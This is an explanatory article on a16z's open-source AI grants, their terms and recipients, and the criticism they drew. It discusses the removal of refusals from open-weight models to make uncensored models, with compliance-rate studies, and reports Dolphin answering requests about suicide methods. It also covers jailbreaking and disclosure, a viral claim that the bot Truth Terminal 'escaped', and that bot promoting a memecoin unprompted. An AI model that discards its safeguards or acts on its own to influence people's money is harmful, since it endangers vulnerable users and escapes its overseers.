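# Reception and criticism of the a16z Open Source AI Grant program

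## The grants, their terms and the praise they drew

The a16z Open Source AI Grant program gives money or computing power to independent developers of open-source artificial intelligence (AI). Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a large Silicon Valley venture capital firm, started the program in August 2023. It announced eight recipients that month, seven in December 2023 and eight in June 2025. Venture capital firms normally buy shares in young companies to sell later at a profit, but a16z takes none in return for these grants. Recipients thanked the firm for supporting work that had little funding. Critics objected that some of the money paid for models with their safeguards removed, and observers noted that a16z stands to gain from a good supply of free AI software.

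Developers use "open source" loosely in AI. Most of the models that the recipients work on are open-weight, which means that anyone can download, run and alter their parameters, the billions of numbers that a model acquires in training, even if the maker does not publish its data and code. Meta's Llama models were the best-known example in 2023, while OpenAI kept the parameters of ChatGPT private. Makers of both kinds usually add safeguards, the training and filters that make a model decline harmful requests. Anyone who has the parameters can train those safeguards away, which produces an uncensored model. How much that matters depends on marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools and sources.

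### What the grants paid for

In *Import AI 339*, a newsletter issue from September 2023, Clark listed the purposes of the first eight grants. Several paid for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset to change how it behaves. One example of fine-tuning is *OpenHermes 7B*, which a developer who goes by Teknium trained on 242,000 entries, most of them text that OpenAI's GPT-4 had generated.

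Another grant paid for shrinking models to run on home computers through quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits. A model with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up about 14 gigabytes. TheBloke, a developer who quantized other people's models, published a 4-bit version of a model of this size, Yarn Mistral 7B, as a 4.15-gigabyte file, which fits on many home graphics cards.

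A downloaded model is still only a file of numbers, and most people need an interface to use it. The first batch included text-generation-webui, a program in which the user pastes in a model's name, clicks to download and load it, and then types a prompt. Companies that serve the public need an inference engine, software that runs a trained model efficiently for many users at once. Answering one request is simple. With thousands arriving together, the engine has to group requests, manage stored intermediate results and suit each calculation to the chip. vLLM does this job, and according to Bornstein, Cui and Raghuram (2026), in *Investing in Inferact*, its team received the program's very first grant. (a16z later invested in the team's company.)

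Six of the eight recipients are known from their own statements or, for vLLM, from a16z's: Teknium, TheBloke, the vLLM team, the developer of text-generation-webui, Eric Hartford and Jon Durbin. Hartford makes uncensored models. Durbin wrote airoboros, a tool that uses one language model to produce training data for another. The other two grants went to fine-tuning for particular industries and, probably, to another set of new fine-tuned models, though Clark's descriptions are short and it is somewhat unclear which of these fits Teknium.

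For the second batch, Bornstein and Radovanovic (2023), in *Announcing Our Latest Open Source AI Grants*, named two areas: tools for training, hosting and evaluating language models, and work on visual AI. The news aggregator article *Boosting Open Source AI* gives seven recipients:

- Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that many developers use as training data
- Axolotl, a fine-tuning tool by Wing Lian
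- SkyPilot, which runs AI jobs across several cloud providers
- LMSys, the group behind the Vicuna model and the Chatbot Arena rankings
- LLaVA, a model that takes in images as well as text
- Deforum, a community for AI animation
- Lucidrains, a developer who writes open versions of influential models

A second aggregator, Best of AI, lists the same names, but both sites probably took them from a16z's announcement, so their agreement adds little evidence. The evidence for LLaVA is stronger because LLaVA (2024) lists the program first in the acknowledgements of its January 2024 release.

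The June 2025 batch took a partly new direction. Radovanovic and Bornstein (2025), in *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation*, said it centred on understanding what the most advanced models can do and testing their limits. Two grants went to benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. SWE-Bench tests models on real problem reports from software projects on GitHub, and ARC Prize uses reasoning tasks that a model cannot pass by memorizing answers. Three grants went to experimenters: Andy Ayrey, who runs a partly autonomous AI persona called truth_terminal; Pliny, who probes the boundaries of AI systems with unusual prompts; and Janus, who explores what a16z called the philosophical and creative frontiers of AI. The remaining three funded the kind of software supported in earlier batches, including the inference engine SGLang, Jaret Burkett's toolkit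 for training image models on consumer hardware, and Open WebUI, an interface that people can run offline. Two of SGLang's developers, Ying Sheng and Lianmin Zheng, also appear in the aggregators' list for December 2023, under LMSys.

### The terms

*Supporting the Open Source AI Community* (Bornstein and Radovanovic, 2023), the launch announcement of August 30, 2023, described the support as "grant funding (not an investment or SAFE note)". A SAFE, or "simple agreement for future equity", is a common contract for funding very young startups. The investor pays now and receives shares later, usually when the company next sells shares at a set price. A developer who took $50,000 on a SAFE would not have to repay it but would owe the investor part of any company that grew out of the project, whereas a grant lets the developer keep the whole company. Bornstein and Radovanovic said they wanted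 recipients to work "without the pressure to generate financial returns".

The fullest public account of the conditions comes from Hartford, a former Microsoft software engineer interviewed for 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI* in the week after the launch. Hartford said that a16z had paid for the computing needed to finish Dolphin, an open imitation of Microsoft's Orca model, and had no control over the project. The one stipulation was that a16z could decide, on release, whether Hartford should thank the firm in the announcement and in the model card, the page of documentation that accompanies a model. The firm also planned a dinner where recipients could meet, "in hopes that some startup ideas may spark", and Hartford said its influence went no further than that.

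This is one recipient's description of one grant, and the others did not all take the same form. Durbin thanked a16z for covering the costs of building models and tools. The developer of text-generation-webui wrote about time and did not mention computing. Hartford's grant seems to have supported more than a single training run. In *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B*, Hartford, Gitter and BlouseJury credited it with helping to start Hartford's home lab as well as making the first Dolphin possible. a16z did not publicly disclose how much it gave.

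### The case for paying

The case for the grants starts with an old argument about open-source software. Volunteers maintain widely used code, but hardly any users pay because the code is free, and the work stops when a volunteer runs out of time or money. Bornstein and Radovanovic added that AI developers are worse off than other volunteers, because even fine-tuning takes a lot of time on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models.

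There is decent evidence that people depended on the funded work, at least for the first two batches, because recipients used one another's work. TheBloke gave instructions for running the shrunken models in text-generation-webui and vLLM. Teknium trained OpenHermes partly on Durbin's airoboros data. The LLaVA team built its largest model on one from the Nous-Hermes series, which Teknium helped to develop, and used SGLang to run it. These developers form a fairly small circle, so the examples do not show how many outsiders relied on the same tools. The firm's cryptocurrency arm, a16z crypto, made the same argument about a broader group in its own field. In *Supporting Public Goods with Gitcoin Grants*, it committed $300,000 to open-source developers and explained that its portfolio companies, and nearly every founder it dealt with, used such tools.

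Other software's dependence on a project is a poor reason for some of the 2025 grants, since nobody's software would break if truth_terminal stopped posting. Radovanovic and Bornstein justified funding the experimenters differently, saying they often reveal unexpected capabilities. That is an argument for funding research, and it needs separate evidence.

The claim that few others pay is less accurate, though it was close to the truth for individuals working at home. TheBloke asked for donations on Patreon and Ko-fi and wrote about wanting to spend more time on the work. *FOSAI Weekly News Roundup (August 2023)* (2023), a post in an online community for open-source AI, encouraged readers to buy Hartford a coffee. But the same post credited a different sponsor, Preemo, for the small version of Dolphin, and a company called Massed Compute provided TheBloke with free hardware. AI Grant's *grants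 for open source projects*, a scheme separate from a16z's, gave developers of very similar tools between $5,000 and $50,000 in cash or computing, without conditions. The LLaVA team, most of them at universities, also had support from Microsoft and from the American and Korean governments.

Other funders still saw a funding gap in 2024. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, chose 14 projects that year for up to $100,000 each plus mentoring. Tech Brew's *Mozilla’s new accelerator aims to support small, open-source AI* (2024) reported that Mozilla wanted to highlight models that might otherwise go without funding. a16z was an early member of a small group of funders, and some of its recipients had several backers.

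According to the LLaVA release, the main stage of training for its 7-billion-parameter model took 8 GPUs for 20 hours, or 160 GPU-hours, and the version with about 35 billion parameters took 32 GPUs for 30 hours, or 960 GPU-hours. A model five times as large thus needed six times the computing, which supports the remark by Bornstein and Radovanovic that the burden grows as open models get larger. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the larger run would cost about $1,900. A university lab can afford that, but it is a serious expense for a hobbyist, particularly as developers seldom get a model right on the first run. Computing costs matter less to someone who writes an interface, which mainly takes hours of work, like any other open-source program. The argument specific to AI's computing costs therefore fits the fine-tuners, while the case for supporting much of the other work depends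 on the general argument about unpaid maintainers.

### Thanks from recipients, and comment from others

The earliest praise came on August 21, 2023, nine days before the public launch, when the pseudonymous developer of text-generation-webui added a note of thanks to the project's front page. In *Acknowledge a16z support*, oobabooga (2023) called the grant generous and expected it to "allow me to dedicate more time" to the software. On the page for a compressed version of Yarn Mistral, TheBloke thanked a16z at both the top and the bottom. jondurbin, in *airoboros*, and Teknium each sent the firm a "huge thank you". The LLaVA team only listed the program's name.

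Thanks from grant recipients are weak evidence of what developers in general thought, especially since a16z could ask for thanks under the terms Hartford described. Hartford's statement in *Dolphin 2.1* that a16z had sponsored the model's training may have reflected gratitude, those terms, or both. Such acknowledgements are better evidence of where the money went. Hartford later said the grant made the first Dolphin possible, which implies that the model would not have been made without it. This is a stronger claim than that of oobabooga, who had already built text-generation-webui and expected only to have more time to work on it.

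People whom a16z had not paid wrote little about the program. The friendliest notice in the trade press, The Decoder's *Open source AI projects get a much-needed boost with new grant program*, praises the program in its headline, then briefly summarizes a16z's own reasons for it. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, was less enthusiastic and treated the grants as a move in a "culture war" over who should control AI. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison praised some of the funded work without mentioning the grant. Willison (2024), in *teknium/OpenHermes-2.5*, wrote that Teknium's models had an excellent reputation and often ranked high on leaderboards.

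Developers are not known to have debated the grants themselves on Hacker News or on r/LocalLLaMA, the Reddit forum for people who run models at home, so their wider opinion of the program is unknown. A related Hacker News discussion, *Donating AI credits to open source projects*, was about companies in general. One participant proposed that large companies give AI credits to important projects. Another replied that if the projects were so critical, companies should donate money and let the maintainer decide how to spend it. By that standard, oobabooga's grant, which paid for the developer's time, was the better kind of help, and Hartford's, which Hartford said paid a computing bill, was closer to what the second participant disliked.

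## The charge that the grants pay for removing safeguards

a16z was open about funding this kind of work. In the launch post of August 2023, Bornstein and Radovanovic listed "removing censorship from LLM outputs" among the projects that advance open-source AI and help people understand it. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind a chatbot.) The Decoder mentioned "uncensored LLM fine-tuning" in its summary of the first batch and passed no comment on it. The criticism came the following week, when the technology news site 404 Media reported that a16z was backing a model that would give users information about suicide methods.

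### The 404 Media test

The reporter compared ChatGPT with two of Hartford's models: dolphin-llama2-7b, from the Dolphin project that a16z sponsored, and the older WizardLM-7B-Uncensored. The test ran on a local computer in text-generation-webui, which a16z was also funding. ChatGPT refused all the questions. Hartford's models responded as follows:

| Subject of the question | dolphin-llama2-7b | WizardLM-7B-Uncensored |
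|---|---|---|
| Suicide methods | Gave a warning and a hotline number, then answered when the reporter insisted | No result published |
| A plan to round up a minority | Objected to the question, then offered some ideas when pressed | Offered a plan |
| A racist claim about intelligence | Rejected the claim as unsupported by evidence | Called the subject controversial, then partly accepted the claim |

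Dolphin was more cautious than the word "uncensored" suggests. The reporter also published only a few exchanges, and a language model can answer the same question differently each time, so the test shows that Dolphin could give a harmful answer but not how often it would.

The article's reporter accepted that nobody outside OpenAI can properly check its systems for bias. He or she also compared uncensored models to downloadable blueprints for 3D-printed guns, and concluded that nobody, including a16z, knew what would happen once anyone could use the models. The article did not go so far as to say that a16z should have withheld the money. a16z did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

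No AI safety researcher is known to have criticised or defended the program by name in any detail. Clark came closest in his newsletter, where he treated the grants mainly as politics. Many researchers worry about open-weight models in general, but that is not evidence of what they think of these grants.

A critic who holds the grants responsible for harm must show four things: that a16z paid for the model, that the model answers requests that models with safeguards refuse, that those answers add risk beyond what existing technology already poses, and that the model would not have existed without the grant.

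### Whether a16z paid for the models

According to Hartford, a16z paid for the computing behind Dolphin, so the premise is true of the project as a whole. It is less certain for the model the reporter tested. That model has 7 billion parameters, the smallest size of Llama 2, and Preemo apparently sponsored the small version of Dolphin, so a16z may have paid only for a larger version.

WizardLM-7B-Uncensored, which gave the worse answer on race, is older than the program. Hartford's May 2023 essay *Uncensored Models* had already linked to it.

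Some of the grants supported uncensored models less directly. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, found TheBloke among the 20 accounts whose uncensored models had the most downloads. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, listed Axolotl, the fine-tuning tool from the second batch, among the programs people use to make such models. But TheBloke also compressed ordinary models, and Axolotl can fine-tune a model for any purpose. Objecting to those grants means objecting to general-purpose AI software, a much broader charge than the one against Hartford's grant.

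### How often uncensored models answer

The strongest evidence for this charge concerns how uncensored models respond to harmful requests. Lin and colleagues put 55 such requests to 84 uncensored models and 22 guarded ones. The uncensored models answered 69% of the time and the guarded ones 23%. Sokhansanj used a different set of 50 requests and found that 20 modified models complied with 80.0% on average, against 19.2% for unmodified models. An earlier version of the paper gave 74.1% for the modified models. Sokhansanj used GPT-5 to judge the answers, and its judgments of whether a model had complied matched a human reader's in 99.7% of 300 sampled cases.

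Models with safeguards still answered about one harmful request in five, and a high response rate does not mean that the answers are accurate or useful.

### Marginal risk

Hartford told 404 Media that "the information is already in the base model". A base model has learned from a huge amount of text but has not yet been taught to hold a conversation, so it can continue a passage but is awkward to question. Meta had already published the base version of Llama 2, so Hartford's fine-tuning mostly made existing knowledge easier to get at. Unguarded base models are also very popular. Mistral-7B-v0.1, the most downloaded model in Lin and colleagues' count at almost 20 million downloads, is a base model that never had safeguards to remove. In 2023, Dolphin can't have added much to what a skilled and determined person could already do.

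Other users may depend more on a refusal. The essay *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones* makes a useful distinction in its title. A criminal will look for a way around a safeguard, but a person in crisis who asks a chatbot about suicide probably will not, and a refusal and a hotline number could matter to that person. A chatbot can also encourage its users, which a web page with the same facts does not do. Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher quoted in Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), was less concerned about the information than about chatbots that egg their users on.

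Uncensored models have become much more common since the grant. According to Michigan Public, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, listed over 6,000 models in May 2026 whose makers had removed refusals with one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026) counted 3,471 original uncensored models published on the site between January 2024 and March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed copies. Lin and colleagues reported a larger figure of 11,598, but about three quarters of those are compressed copies and some are base models.

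Uncensored models are still a small share of the models on Hugging Face. Sokhansanj recorded 8,608 repositories (the pages that hold a model's files) for them, less than half a percent of the more than 2 million models on the site at the time. Together they had 43.1 million downloads, not much more than the 38.4 million for a single popular Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

It is harder to establish what people do with uncensored models. Garcia and colleagues found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used them, 30% of which used Dolphin models. They used GPT-5 to classify the applications and reported that 25% were explicitly malicious, but no human checked its accuracy. Two security professionals working with Lin and colleagues read through 229 similar applications and judged 14, or 6%, to be built for malicious services. All 14 offered role-play or storytelling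 that the study classed as "not safe for work", and one imitated Hitler. Most of the rest had benign purposes. The difference between the 25% and 6% figures could come from different definitions, the later date of the larger study or errors by GPT-5. The 1,643 applications averaged about seven stars each (a star is roughly a bookmark), so most of them probably had few users.

In one of the more serious cases, Lin and colleagues traced Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service with over 14,000 active users, to Dolphin 2.8 and 2.9. The service prohibited role-play involving child sexual abuse and had begun to remove such material, but some users got around the rules. In another case, Garcia and colleagues found hacking tools built on Dolphin 2.6. Hartford credited a16z with funding the first Dolphin and version 2.1, but it is unclear who paid for the later versions.

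Few traces of uncensored models have been found in criminal circles. Lin and colleagues found 32 relevant listings among 16,106 on three underground forums. Michigan Public called the evidence anecdotal and gave examples such as a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives. The lack of documented harm is only weakly reassuring, because these models run on people's own computers, where nobody can monitor the requests. The studies count models, applications and forum posts, but do not show how much of the misuse would have happened anyway with other tools.

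Marginal risk also depends on how capable the model is. A 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 offered little that a search engine did not. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones by late 2025. Removing the refusals from a model that can find and exploit software flaws is more serious than removing them from the first Dolphin, even if the developer does the same work.

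### Removing refusals and removing knowledge

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests leaves the relevant information in its parameters, so it becomes accessible again if someone trains the refusals away. Developers can instead filter dangerous material out of the training data, which leaves less of it to recover. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cited evidence that such filtering prevents misuse more robustly, although it described technical protections for open-weight models in general as immature.

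Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the exercises used in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, but kept general coding skills. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

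The filtering therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The effect was probably modest partly because exploiting a program takes much the same skill as writing or repairing one. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, also pointed out that the new model shares its base with K3 and differs mainly in later training. If so, Moonshot mostly withheld extra practice rather than erasing knowledge, and the new model probably retains what K3 had already learned about hacking.

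Moonshot justified the cut with an argument close to marginal risk. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes the company as saying it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot reported that an open model from DeepSeek, another Chinese company, scored 85.7% on the same test, so Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 81%, gave attackers little that they could not already download.

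If Hartford is right that the dangerous information is already in a published base model, much of the responsibility lies with the company that trained and released it. His reply would be wrong for a base model whose maker had filtered the data well, but removing the refusals from that model would also do less damage. Grants can pay for this filtering. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* asks for ways to find hazardous training data without throwing out a lot of harmless science. None of a16z's grants is known to have paid for this kind of work.

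### Who should decide what a model refuses

Hartford's defence also rests on grounds other than risk. In *Uncensored Models*, Hartford argued that ChatGPT's refusals reflect American culture and a liberal bias, that other groups deserve models with their own values, and that refusals obstruct legitimate work such as writing a novel with evil characters. Hartford also argued that software on a person's own computer should do what its owner wants, like a toaster or a knife, and that the owner is responsible for the result.

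Hartford's essay says it is good for popular public chatbots to resist answering dangerous questions, and Hartford told 404 Media that whoever runs the service should set such rules. A Catholic charity and Planned Parenthood could then start from the same model and each add its own rules.

This works reasonably well for an organisation that adds rules before offering the model to the public. It does not help when a private person downloads the model, because nobody other than the user is there to add rules. For that case Hartford has only the argument from ownership, a moral position about adults and their tools that better data on misuse could weaken but not settle. Hartford also asked GPT-4 for a rebuttal and published it in *GPT-4's rebuttal to uncensored models*. GPT-4's first objection was that Hartford's essay neglects the risk of misuse. Hartford saw validity in both sides but called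 the original argument stronger "and, of course, correct".

By 2026 others were making a more political version of the case. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing refusals, told Michigan Public that very few companies decide what is acceptable, and that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently.

404 Media also quoted Abeba Birhane, a Mozilla Foundation fellow who studies racism and sexism in training data. Birhane considered a large open dataset and the models trained on it bad, but said that people at least know how they work, while OpenAI's are hard to examine and likely worse. This is a good argument for publishing data and parameters, but a weaker one for removing refusals. Anyone can examine an open-weight model with its safeguards in place, though refusals may sometimes hinder a researcher who wants to find out what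 the model has learned.

### Whether the models needed the grant

Hartford has said that the grant made the first Dolphin possible, but uncensored models in general did not need it. Hartford had published at least four by May 2023, building on earlier work by others. Sokhansanj cites a team that removed most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200. Garcia and colleagues counted at least 1,055 producers of uncensored models by March 2026. A paying customer, Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned a later Dolphin model.

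The grant may have had more influence on which uncensored model people chose. Garcia and colleagues attributed Dolphin's large share of applications mainly to its place in the library of Ollama, a program for running models at home, which lets developers install it with a single command. Dolphin could not have gained that place if it had never been started, but another uncensored model could probably have filled it.

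### The grants to Pliny and Janus

The June 2025 grants funded Pliny and Janus to explore how models behave, Pliny with unusual prompts and Janus from a more philosophical and creative angle. No safety researcher is known to have commented on either grant.

A jailbreak uses clever wording to get a guarded model to answer a forbidden question. It leaves the model unchanged, and as Sokhansanj noted, the provider may be able to patch the weakness, whereas an uncensored model works without restrictions by design and passes freely between users. AI developers also pay companies for red-teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix it. One such company is Alice, a security firm whose head spoke to Michigan Public. A grant for the same work can help safety in the same way, and an independent researcher may try things that a company's own testers would not.

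Whether it helps depends mostly on how the researcher discloses the findings. If the researcher tells the developer first and publishes later, users get a safer model. If the researcher posts a working jailbreak straight away, anyone can use it until the developer responds, and with an open-weight model no fix will reach the copies people have already downloaded. Radovanovic and Bornstein did not mention any rule about disclosure. They praised the experimenters for revealing unexpected capabilities, which interest attackers as well as developers. a16z could have answered most of the objection, at no cost, by requiring Pliny to report weaknesses privately before publishing them.

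The objection is weak in Janus's case, because the work a16z described is not aimed at refusals. Long exploratory conversations may show behaviour that standard tests miss, but they are harder to repeat than a benchmark. Their value for safety therefore depends on whether Janus records them well enough for other researchers to check.

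## The firm's commercial and political interest in open AI

People who call the grants self-interested can mean different things. a16z might benefit from cheap, open AI models and tools, whoever funds them. It might use the grants to meet developers early and invest in their companies later. Or the grants might improve its standing in disputes over AI regulation.

### Cheap AI and a16z's portfolio

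a16z gains from cheap, open AI if the companies it owns shares in use a lot of AI, and if open models and tools lower their costs. The firm has more or less confirmed this itself. Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025), in *The State of American AI Policy*, a podcast from the firm, discussed why open-source AI is "not just ideology, but business strategy". Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, a policy paper that a16z published, argued that free code lowers the cost of research and makes it much easier to form a company. They also cited research that switching from closed models to open ones in 2025 would have cut average prices by over 70%.

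A startup that charges a customer $20 a month and spends $12 of it on a closed model keeps $8. If an open model costs 70% less, the startup would spend $3.60 and keep $16.40. Competition would probably force it to pass some of the saving on to customers, but lower prices would also attract more customers. The saving matters more as companies use more AI. Bornstein and colleagues expect demand for inference (running trained models) to grow massively because AI agents work for longer and generate more text at each step. They described the investment in vLLM's company as a bet on many different AI applications, with "open, low cost inference" to support them.

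The firm's statement is good evidence that it has an interest in open AI, since it has little reason to invent one. But that interest does not explain the grants very well. A rival venture firm whose startups run vLLM gets the same saving without giving the developers anything, so an investor that cared only about cheap software could let others fund it. A very large firm has somewhat more reason to pay, because more of the benefit reaches companies it partly owns. Early access to investments and a better reputation would be stronger motives, because a16z would not have to share them with every other investor.

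### Grants as a route to investments

The best evidence on early access comes from three companies that grew out of funded projects and have each raised a seed round, a startup's first large outside investment. The figures below come from *Inferact Announces $150 Million Seed Financing* (2026), a notice by Cooley, the law firm that advised Inferact; Bloomberg Law's *Group Behind Chatbot Arena Raises Funds for $600 Million Startup* (2025); and RadixArk's launch announcement.

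| Funded project | Grant | Company and seed round | Lead investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | 2023 | Inferact, January 2026: $150 million at an $800 million valuation | a16z and Lightspeed |
| LMSys (Chatbot Arena) | December 2023 | LMArena, May 2025: $100 million at a $600 million valuation | a16z and UC Investments |
| SGLang | June 2025 | RadixArk, May 2026: $100 million at a $400 million valuation | Accel and Spark Capital |

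Bornstein and colleagues wrote that a16z's investment in Inferact was "especially close to our hearts" because the firm had supported vLLM on a small scale since 2023. It had given the project a grant and hosted the first vLLM meetup in its office. Bornstein had also co-written the launch post for the grants. SiliconANGLE's *Inferact launches with $150M in funding to commercialize vLLM* (2026) reported that Inferact seems to be planning a paid version of vLLM that customers can use without managing servers, and that its team will keep improving the free version.

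Other investors knew the team too. Sequoia, another large venture firm, told vLLM's story in *Building the Future*, an article introducing its 2024 open-source fellows, and later joined the Inferact round. Lightspeed co-led the round with a16z, though there is no record of it giving vLLM a grant. By 2026 vLLM was so widely used that investors in AI software would have wanted a share. a16z does not seem to have got a discount either, since $800 million is a very high valuation for a company at launch.

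Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by asking users to choose between two answers, was still an academic project when LMSYS received its grant. In response to a question about conflicts of interest, LMSYS (2024) said the Arena ran only on gifts of money and computing credits, with "no strings attached". The following year, a16z co-led LMArena's seed round. In *Investing in LMArena*, Midha (2025) called a16z one of the company's "founding investors" and did not mention the grant.

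LMArena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, gave a fuller account of a16z's early support in Latent Space's *[State of Evals] LMArena’s $1.7B Vision* (2026), an episode of a podcast for AI engineers. He said that Midha, a general partner at a16z, found the team at Berkeley, "gave us some grants" and formed a legal entity for them before they had decided to start a business. Midha told them they could walk away at any time, in which case a16z would have lost the money. Angelopoulos called this a "very aggressive investment move". It is unclear whether these grants included the program's December 2023 grant. Midha's practical help may well have mattered more than any of the grants.

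By January 2026 LMArena had raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. If this valuation and the seed round's both include the money raised in those rounds, the seed investors' shares were worth about 2.6 times their original value on paper in less than eight months.

LMArena now faces a harder question about conflicts of interest than the one LMSys answered in 2024, because it sells evaluation services and a venture firm with many AI investments owns part of it. LMArena promised to remain neutral and publish its evaluation methods, and Angelopoulos said that no developer can pay to appear on the public leaderboard or to leave it. Midha listed "maintaining neutrality under commercial pressure" among the company's challenges.

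SGLang is the counterexample, and it involves some of the same people. Two grants to SGLang's Lianmin Zheng and Ying Sheng did not lead to an investment by a16z. In the December 2023 list by Bornstein and Radovanovic, Zheng and Sheng share the LMSys grant with Wei-Lin Chiang, who became one of the leaders of LMArena. Radovanovic and Bornstein gave Sheng and Zheng another grant in June 2025. Ten months later Sheng's company, RadixArk, announced its seed round and named 22 investors, not including a16z. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, AMD back $100M round for AI tooling startup RadixArk* (2026) also described Accel and Spark as the leaders. a16z may have made an offer and lost, or may have preferred not to back two competing inference engines.

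Two of the program's 23 grants came before large investments by a16z in the recipients' companies. It is unclear whether the grants helped a16z make those investments, because the firm tended to choose projects that were already popular, and popular projects attract investors anyway. Recipients can also have many donors. LMSYS, for example, thanks 19, including Nvidia, Google Cloud and a16z. A test would compare how often a16z invests in grant recipients with how often it invests in similar developers who received no grant, but nobody seems to have published one.

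The grants probably help a16z get to know developers early. Hartford's account of a dinner where the firm hoped recipients would come up with startup ideas suggests that a16z had this in mind from the start. There is much less reason to think that a grant secures a deal.

### Standing in disputes over regulation

Clark raised the political motive soon after the launch, writing in *Import AI* that the grants would help a16z "portray itself as being on the side of the 'little guy'" in coming debates about AI power and centralization. He described two camps in AI, one that wants some form of central control for safety and another that believes spreading models and tools widely is safer. He put a16z in the second.

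Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with the kind of AI that the grants support, so his reading calls for some caution. But he did not condemn the program or accuse the firm of insincerity. His short item mostly describes the funded projects and the wider dispute over open AI, and his remark about the "little guy" is a prediction about a16z's public image.

The prediction was accurate about a16z's language. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) declared that it was time to "stand up for Little Tech", meaning startups, and called bad government policy the greatest threat to them. In *Ben Horowitz*, a July podcast episode, Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini (2026) discussed a growing push to restrict open models and what would happen if a few leading labs came to dominate AI. Horowitz argued that open models are critical for security, innovation and competition.

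Ramaswamy and Perault set out what the firm wants from lawmakers:

- Governments should punish harmful uses of AI and leave the development of open models alone.
- Developers of open models should not be liable when someone else misuses them. In most cases the company that brings a product to customers should be responsible.
- Lawmakers should avoid both bans and "bans in disguise", such as a duty to revoke a model's license, which open-source licenses do not allow.
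- Governments should buy open-source software, fund it and give researchers and startups access to public computing.

These rules would help many of the recipients, including Hartford and other makers of uncensored models. Ramaswamy and Perault criticized SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, partly because it would have required safeguards against misuse that developers of open models have little power to prevent. They also relied on marginal risk, citing a US government report that recommended monitoring open-weight models without restricting them.

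a16z clearly has a stake in the outcome, but there is little sign that it uses the grants to influence it. Ramaswamy and Perault had an obvious opportunity. They praised Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund for giving over €24.6 million to more than 60 open-source projects, yet their paper never mentions a16z's own grants. Much of their argument concerns China. They reported that 80% of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones, a problem that small grants to hobbyists can't do much about.

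Critics of the firm's politics have concentrated on sums larger than the grants. *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026) states that a16z helped launch a $100 million super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts) and successfully pushed for an executive order against state AI laws. Johnston surveyed 18 companies in which a16z invested for The Midas Project, a watchdog group. If a16z gave its 23 grant recipients an average of $200,000 each, which is only a guess, the grants would total $4.6 million, a small amount compared with the super PAC.

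In Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), Masnick wrote that the "little tech" slogan had always rung hollow because Andreessen had sat for years on the board of Meta, which he considers the company most opposed to little tech. The Meta connection also bears on the grants, because Meta published the Llama models that Hartford and others fine-tuned. Their work could help small developers and also make Meta's models more attractive.

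Clark is the only critic known to have tied the grants to a16z's political aims. Showing that the program improved the firm's standing would require further evidence, such as a lawmaker citing it or developers coming to trust a16z because of it, and none has been found.

### Truth Terminal and where the program ends

The best-known gift connected with a16z came from outside the program and went to Truth Terminal, an AI persona that Andy Ayrey, a web designer in New Zealand, built on one of Meta's Llama models. It began posting jokes and musings on X in June 2024. According to DL News' *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge*, Andreessen posted "FREE @truth_terminal" on July 8, and the bot replied with a bitcoin address and a list of things it could use money for, including its own processor and a token of appreciation for its creator. Andreessen then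 sent $50,000 in bitcoin.

In October someone else created GOAT, a memecoin (a cryptocurrency based on a joke) named after an obscene image that the bot often posted about, and the bot endorsed it. When GOAT's total value was about $150 million, an X account known for alarming posts about AI claimed that Andreessen had paid the bot "to help it escape into the wild" and that it had "spawned" the coin. Many readers took this to mean that an AI had used a billionaire's money to launch its own currency. GOAT's total value reached $300 million later that week.

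The bot did not escape, which would have meant copying itself to computers beyond its owner's control or otherwise running when its owner wanted it to stop. Ayrey controlled the account, monitored its posts and had created the bitcoin wallet. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* pointed out that Ayrey could change the bot's code or shut it down at any moment, and that Andreessen knew he was giving the money to a person. Ayrey said that neither he nor the bot had made the coin.

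The bot had some independence, though far less than the viral story suggested. Ayrey gave it limited autonomy to post on X, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. The Information reported that it promoted GOAT without any prompting from Ayrey. That is a reason to watch such bots closely, since their posts can affect what people do with their money.

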